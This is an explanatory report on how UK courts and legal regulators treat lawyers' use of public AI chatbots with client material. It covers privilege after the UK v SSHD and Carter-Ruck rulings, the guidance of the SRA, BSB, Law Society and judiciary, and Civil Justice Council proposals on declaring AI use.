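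A version of the SRA's reporting guidance that predates the judgment told solicitors to comply with a production notice even if the material was privileged. The law firm RPC noted in *SRA powers and client legal professional privilege*, also written before the judgment, that the SRA's codes did not mention clients' privilege. Iain Miller, a specialist in legal regulation, now advises firms to exclude privileged material from everything they disclose to the SRA. In Legal Futures' *The SRA and privileged material* (2026), he explains that many firms used to hand it over while reserving the right to object later, but can no longer do so.

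A solicitor in Mr Mohammed's position could still tell the SRA what kind of documents they uploaded, when, to which service and for how many clients. Section 44B lets the SRA demand confidential documents that are not privileged, such as the Home Office's letters. But the solicitor would need each client's waiver before sending the draft emails containing legal advice.

Taken literally, the tribunal's warning means that uploading the emails ended their privilege, so *Carter-Ruck* would not protect them and the SRA could demand them. But if the tribunal was wrong, a solicitor who handed them over would be disclosing privileged advice to a regulator without the client's permission. It is safer to treat the emails as privileged and ask the client for permission to disclose them.

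A client's refusal can also hurt the solicitor, because the privileged emails might show, for example, that the client had agreed to the use of ChatGPT. In *SRA privilege ruling may be problem for solicitors under investigation* (Rose, 2026), the barrister Patricia Robertson KC argues that the SRA would have to give solicitors the benefit of the doubt on points that privileged material might clear up. Courts already do this when they consider ordering lawyers to pay costs caused by their own misconduct.

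The ruling interprets a power over solicitors, so it does not directly decide what the IAA or the ICO can demand. It also may not last, because the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the SRA's appeal over two days in April 2027. The SRA has meanwhile paused about 1,000 of its 2,000 investigations to consider the ruling's effect. *MPs call for legislation to overturn Carter-Ruck privilege ruling* (Rose, 2026) reports that MPs also called for legislation in November, but their proposals concerned money laundering checks by the Financial Conduct Authority, not the SRA's power to investigate a careless upload.

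## What regulators and judges now expect of lawyers

Senior judges in England and Wales began warning their colleagues about public AI tools almost two years before the Upper Tribunal warned lawyers. New Law Journal's *Judges advised on AI* (2023) reported the first official guidance, under which judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". Regulators now give barristers and solicitors similar advice, and two of the regulators quote UK v SSHD. But the regulators' advice depends mostly on providers' contracts and settings, which the tribunal did not examine.

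### The guidance for judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) appeared in October 2025, a few weeks before the panel's decision, and includes an explanation that the decision lacks. According to the guidance, public chatbots remember whatever users enter and can draw on it when answering other people, so anything a judge types "could become publicly known". This exaggerates how readily a model repeats one user's text to another, but the risk still justifies caution because a judge cannot easily check what a provider will do with the text later.

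The judiciary also advises judges to disable the chat history where possible, saying this should prevent training and lead to permanent deletion after 30 days. In ChatGPT, turning off training does not delete chats, which stay in the account until the user deletes them. The error matters little to a judge who follows the whole guidance, which says to assume the data is being disclosed even with the history off, but it could mislead a solicitor who copied only the advice about settings.

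The judiciary has no objection to the kind of work Mr Mohammed gave ChatGPT, and its list of potentially useful tasks includes summarising long texts and composing emails. But it had given judges a different tool. In its April edition, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) introduced Copilot Chat, which it called a private AI tool, on judges' own devices. This may be why the panel chose Microsoft Copilot as its example of a safe alternative.

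Under the judiciary's own reporting procedure, a judge who accidentally discloses confidential information to a chatbot should contact a senior judge and the Judicial Office, and report any disclosure of personal data as a data incident. The tribunal's view that lawyers need to tell their regulator about an upload is closer to this procedure than to the SRA's rules, under which the duty to report depends on how serious the breach is.

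### Barristers and the outsourcing rule

The Bar Council, which represents barristers, updated its advice before the decision became public. Its *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) stresses the need to protect client confidentiality. The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers, issued guidance on AI on 18 May 2026. According to *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026), the BSB was the first major legal regulator in England and Wales to issue detailed guidance on the subject.

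The tribunal's statement on uploads appears only in a footnote to the Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026). The footnote quotes the headnote, so it leaves out the words "We also observe" and the tribunal's reassurance about closed AI tools. In the main text, the BSB tells barristers to consider the risks to privilege, but notes that judges, not the BSB, rule on such matters.

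The BSB objects to free chatbots on a different basis, because it treats any use of AI as outsourcing under rule C86 of its handbook. A barrister therefore needs terms that require the provider to keep client information confidential and to process personal data only as the barrister instructs. The BSB thinks free public tools are unlikely to meet these conditions and are usually too risky for legal work or any task about a particular client, even an administrative one. This is a sounder basis than the tribunal's, because a barrister can read the terms and does not have to decide whether a private chat is "in the public domain".

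The outsourcing approach also covers leaks between colleagues. Barristers in the same chambers are self-employed and sometimes act for opposing sides. If they share one AI assistant, a barrister might see an opponent's prompts or infer something about the opponent's client from the answers. The BSB tells barristers to consider this risk even if the assistant is a closed AI tool and nothing leaves the chambers.

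Barristers also have to think about what other people have uploaded. The BSB says that if a client or instructing solicitor seems to have used a chatbot, the barrister may need to consider whether this has compromised privilege, and to advise the client. If a client brings a ChatGPT summary of a previous lawyer's advice to a first meeting, for example, the barrister should find out which account the client used, and warn the client not to upload anything more until the two of them have discussed it.

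### The Law Society and the immigration regulator

The Law Society represents solicitors but does not regulate them. In its guide, *Generative AI*, it tells solicitors not to put any confidential data into free online services where the user has no other relationship with the provider. If a firm buys or develops a tool for internal use, the Law Society leaves the decision to the firm, subject to the terms of use. It also warns that a product built on another company's AI model may pass file names and authorship details to that company. A file named after an asylum seeker could therefore identify the client even if the text does not.

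Fields wrote that the Law Society cites the tribunal's warning, but the Law Society's guide does not mention UK v SSHD. It discusses *Ayinde* and an April 2026 case in which a judge referred two solicitors to the SRA over inaccurate citations. The guide also says that the SRA has no specific guidance on using generative AI for clients, so it predates the SRA's August notice.

Immigration advisers have less guidance. Mr Mohammed told the tribunal that the IAA had issued nothing specific on AI, and it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. It has instead commissioned training videos. The Immigration Advice Authority's *IAA newsletter July 2026* (2026) announced that ten were available to advisers, including one on AI in the tribunal. An adviser who is not also a solicitor must therefore rely on the tribunal's warning and the IAA's general rules on confidentiality and outsourcing,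 which do not mention AI. The gap is notable because the adviser whose uploads prompted the warning was working under the IAA.

### The SRA's warning notice

The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI*, of 17 August 2026, has had more influence on solicitors than any of this guidance is likely to have, because the SRA can discipline them. A warning notice explains how existing rules apply and does not create new ones. The SRA takes it into account when deciding whether to act against someone, and solicitors who do not have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action.

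The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society Gazette, and several investigations were continuing. They concerned inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. The published total does not show how many reports involved uploads, and a report is not a finding of misconduct. Mr Mohammed reported himself in October 2025, so his report is presumably one of the 42. The SRA says it has already seen confidential client information entered into public AI tools, so UK v SSHD is probably not its only example.

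The SRA was more careful than the tribunal in several respects. It acknowledged that the decision was mainly about false authorities, and introduced the passage from paragraph 21 with the verb "observed". It quoted the tribunal's claim that an upload places information in the public domain, but said only that this "will likely" breach confidentiality and that privilege "may be permanently waived", whereas the tribunal had stated both as certainties. The SRA also left out the tribunal's statement that uploads should go to the ICO in any event.

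But the SRA added the word "permanently", and it repeats the idea later in the notice when it refers to the "irreparable consequences" of sharing confidential information. English courts have often protected privileged documents after a leak or a mistake, so a solicitor should not assume that an upload has permanently ended the client's privilege.

The SRA also changed the reasoning. The tribunal reasoned that the client loses privilege because the uploaded document is in the public domain. The SRA wrote that an upload will likely breach confidentiality and that "as a result" privilege may be waived. The SRA's reasoning is harder to defend. The firm it fined for showing thousands of client files to a prospective buyer had certainly breached confidentiality, but it would be surprising if all those clients had also lost the right to withhold their solicitor's advice from an opponent.

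The SRA also went further than the tribunal on AI tools, and its position here is stronger. Unlike the tribunal, it recommends no product. It warns that even when a firm pays for a tool, the risk depends on the provider's terms, the settings and the technical design. It also tells in-house solicitors to take care with AI tools their employers have developed, which may not suit legal work.

The SRA relies on its four conditions for client data instead of the tribunal's division between open and closed tools. The conditions are a secure environment, no unauthorised access, no unauthorised training on the data and limited retention.

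The SRA does not define a secure environment or set a maximum period for keeping data, which is consistent with its general approach of setting standards and letting firms decide how to meet them. It also does not specify who must authorise training on client data. The duty of confidentiality exists for the client's benefit, so the safest reading is that the client must give that authorisation.

### One email in three tools

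To see how the four conditions apply, suppose a solicitor has drafted an email to a client whose asylum claim has failed. The email explains that the Home Office did not believe that the police had questioned her about her brother's political party. It adds that officials seem to have misread her interview. The solicitor wants to use an AI tool to make the email easier to read.

The table compares three ways of doing this. In the first two columns, the solicitor uses ChatGPT under its late 2026 terms without the client's informed consent.

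| SRA condition | Free account, default settings | Paid personal account, training off | Tool under the firm's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment | Doubtful, because the firm does not control the account | Doubtful, for the same reason | Met, if the firm has checked and configured the tool |
| No unauthorised access | Not met, because provider staff may read the email | Not met, because staff may still read it for some purposes | Met, if the contract and the firm's file permissions restrict access |
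| No unauthorised training | Not met | Met for a new chat, unless the solicitor rates an answer | Met, if the contract forbids training |
| Limited retention | Met only if the solicitor deletes the chat promptly and no exception applies | Same | Met, if the firm sets a suitable deletion period |

Uploading to a free account is the most clearly unacceptable case, because the provider may train its models on the client's description of the police interview and the solicitor has no authority to allow that. Deleting the chat the same day would help limit how long the data is kept but would not make the upload acceptable.

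Paying for a personal account and turning training off stops the provider from training on the email, but the firm still cannot manage the account, see what is in it or close it when the solicitor leaves. The provider's staff can also still read the email, for example to investigate abuse. The solicitor might argue that the terms of service authorise these employees, but those terms are an agreement between the solicitor and the provider, and the client has not authorised anyone. If the SRA accepted the solicitor's argument, any provider could satisfy the condition by giving its own staff permission in its terms.

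The third tool can meet all four conditions, but signing a contract is not enough. The firm might buy a suitable service and then break the condition on access by letting every employee search every client's emails, or the condition on retention by keeping all prompts indefinitely because nobody changed the default. Neither mistake sends anything to the public internet, and under the tribunal's simpler division the tool would still count as closed and therefore safe.

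A barrister with the same email would also use the BSB's risk table, which rates the case, the task and the tool separately. Minor editing is a low-risk task, but a vulnerable client makes the case high risk. A general-purpose chatbot is high risk without adequate data protection and medium risk in a secure environment. The BSB asks barristers to consider how these factors interact, so even with a properly contracted tool, the barrister should take more care over this email than over one about a parking fine.

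The SRA's conditions govern the solicitor's conduct, so the client does not necessarily lose privilege in the email if the solicitor fails one of them. A court deciding whether the Home Office could see the email would apply the law of privilege.

### Rules for documents that go to court

The courts have been quicker to regulate what lawyers file than where they upload client documents. The Upper Tribunal has amended its judicial review claim form in response to false citations. Legal Futures reported that the form now includes a statement that the reader can find each authority using the citation provided, and that the authority supports the proposition the lawyer cites it for.

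This wording would have covered the errors in Ms Munir's grounds, including the citation of *Muhandiramge*, a real case on an unrelated subject. It requires the lawyer to find the judgment and read it, whereas a statement that the case existed might have seemed true to a careless lawyer. The new wording does not require lawyers to disclose AI use, so a solicitor who had pasted the client's whole file into ChatGPT could truthfully make the required statement if the citations were correct.

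The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has considered wider rules. It agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group published an interim report on 17 February 2026, two days before UK v SSHD became public. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the April speech on privilege, chaired the group.

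The final report followed at the end of October and made 15 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* lists the main ones. The group wants the committee that writes the civil court rules to issue a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements those rules. Witnesses of fact, who give evidence about events, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts would have to declare any such influence on their reports, in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence.

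Lawyers would not generally have to declare that they had used AI to draft arguments, or say which tools they used. Their existing professional duties would still make them responsible for the accuracy of the documents. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) notes that the group also decided against making parties seek permission to use AI.

The declaration for witnesses may be hard to apply. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports concern among lawyers that even routine preparation and research could count as influence. Translations are also awkward. If a witness writes a statement in Arabic and ChatGPT translates it, the facts are the witness's own, but the English words the judge reads are ChatGPT's.

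The group's approach leaves the problem of uploads to the regulators. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) quotes the group as saying that it focused on the result of using AI, "not on the use itself or the tool that produces the result". That makes sense if the aim is to protect evidence, but confidentiality depends almost entirely on the tool. If a chatbot only corrects the spelling in a witness statement, the substance is unaffected, but the chatbot's provider still receives the whole document.

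The group did recommend that the legal regulators explore joint guidance and include responsible AI use in professional training. Joint guidance could remove some inconsistencies, such as the SRA's reference to permanent waiver, which the BSB's guidance does not contain. It could also help immigration advisers if the IAA took part.

As of early December 2026, these were still recommendations, and the rule committee did not appear to have issued the practice direction. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had already given experts an instruction in line with the group's proposal. The practice direction would govern the civil courts, but the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber has its own procedural rules. The group also called for urgent work on guidance for people without lawyers, whose use of AI was outside its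 terms of reference.

### How many lawyers use unapproved tools

In a survey by the software company Access Legal, 59% of fee earners admitted using unapproved AI applications. The research firm Censuswide carried out the survey in April 2026, questioning 100 leaders of firms and 100 practitioners. The percentage apparently refers only to the practitioners, so it represents about 59 people. The figure was 71% among paralegals and 57% among solicitors.

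Even if Censuswide had chosen the 100 practitioners at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, and wider for paralegals and solicitors separately. The company's announcement does not explain how Censuswide found the practitioners. Some may also have been reluctant to admit breaking their firm's rules, in which case the true figure would be higher.

The survey also covered more than the conduct in UK v SSHD, because an unapproved tool might not be public and "client work" could mean asking a general legal question. The published results do not show how many respondents had uploaded a confidential document to a public AI tool.

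Access Legal contrasts the 59% with the 68% of leaders who said they could fully see how their firms used AI and believed there was no risk of unapproved use. It presents the contrast as a sign that many leaders do not know what their staff are doing. That is plausible, but the announcement does not show that the leaders and practitioners worked at the same firms, so some leaders may have been right about their own. The company also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it recommends that firms give staff approved AI tools.

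The Law Society's guide cites a larger survey of more than 1,000 UK lawyers and legal professionals by LexisNexis, which sells an AI research tool to lawyers. Of those surveyed, 95% expected generative AI to have a noticeable effect on the law, and two-thirds had mixed feelings about it. These answers don't show how many lawyers put client documents into public AI tools.

The SRA's 42 reports are no better as a measure, because uploads are much harder to detect than false citations. A judge can find an invented case by looking it up, but an upload usually leaves no trace in the documents a lawyer files. The Upper Tribunal learned of Mr Mohammed's only because he told it.
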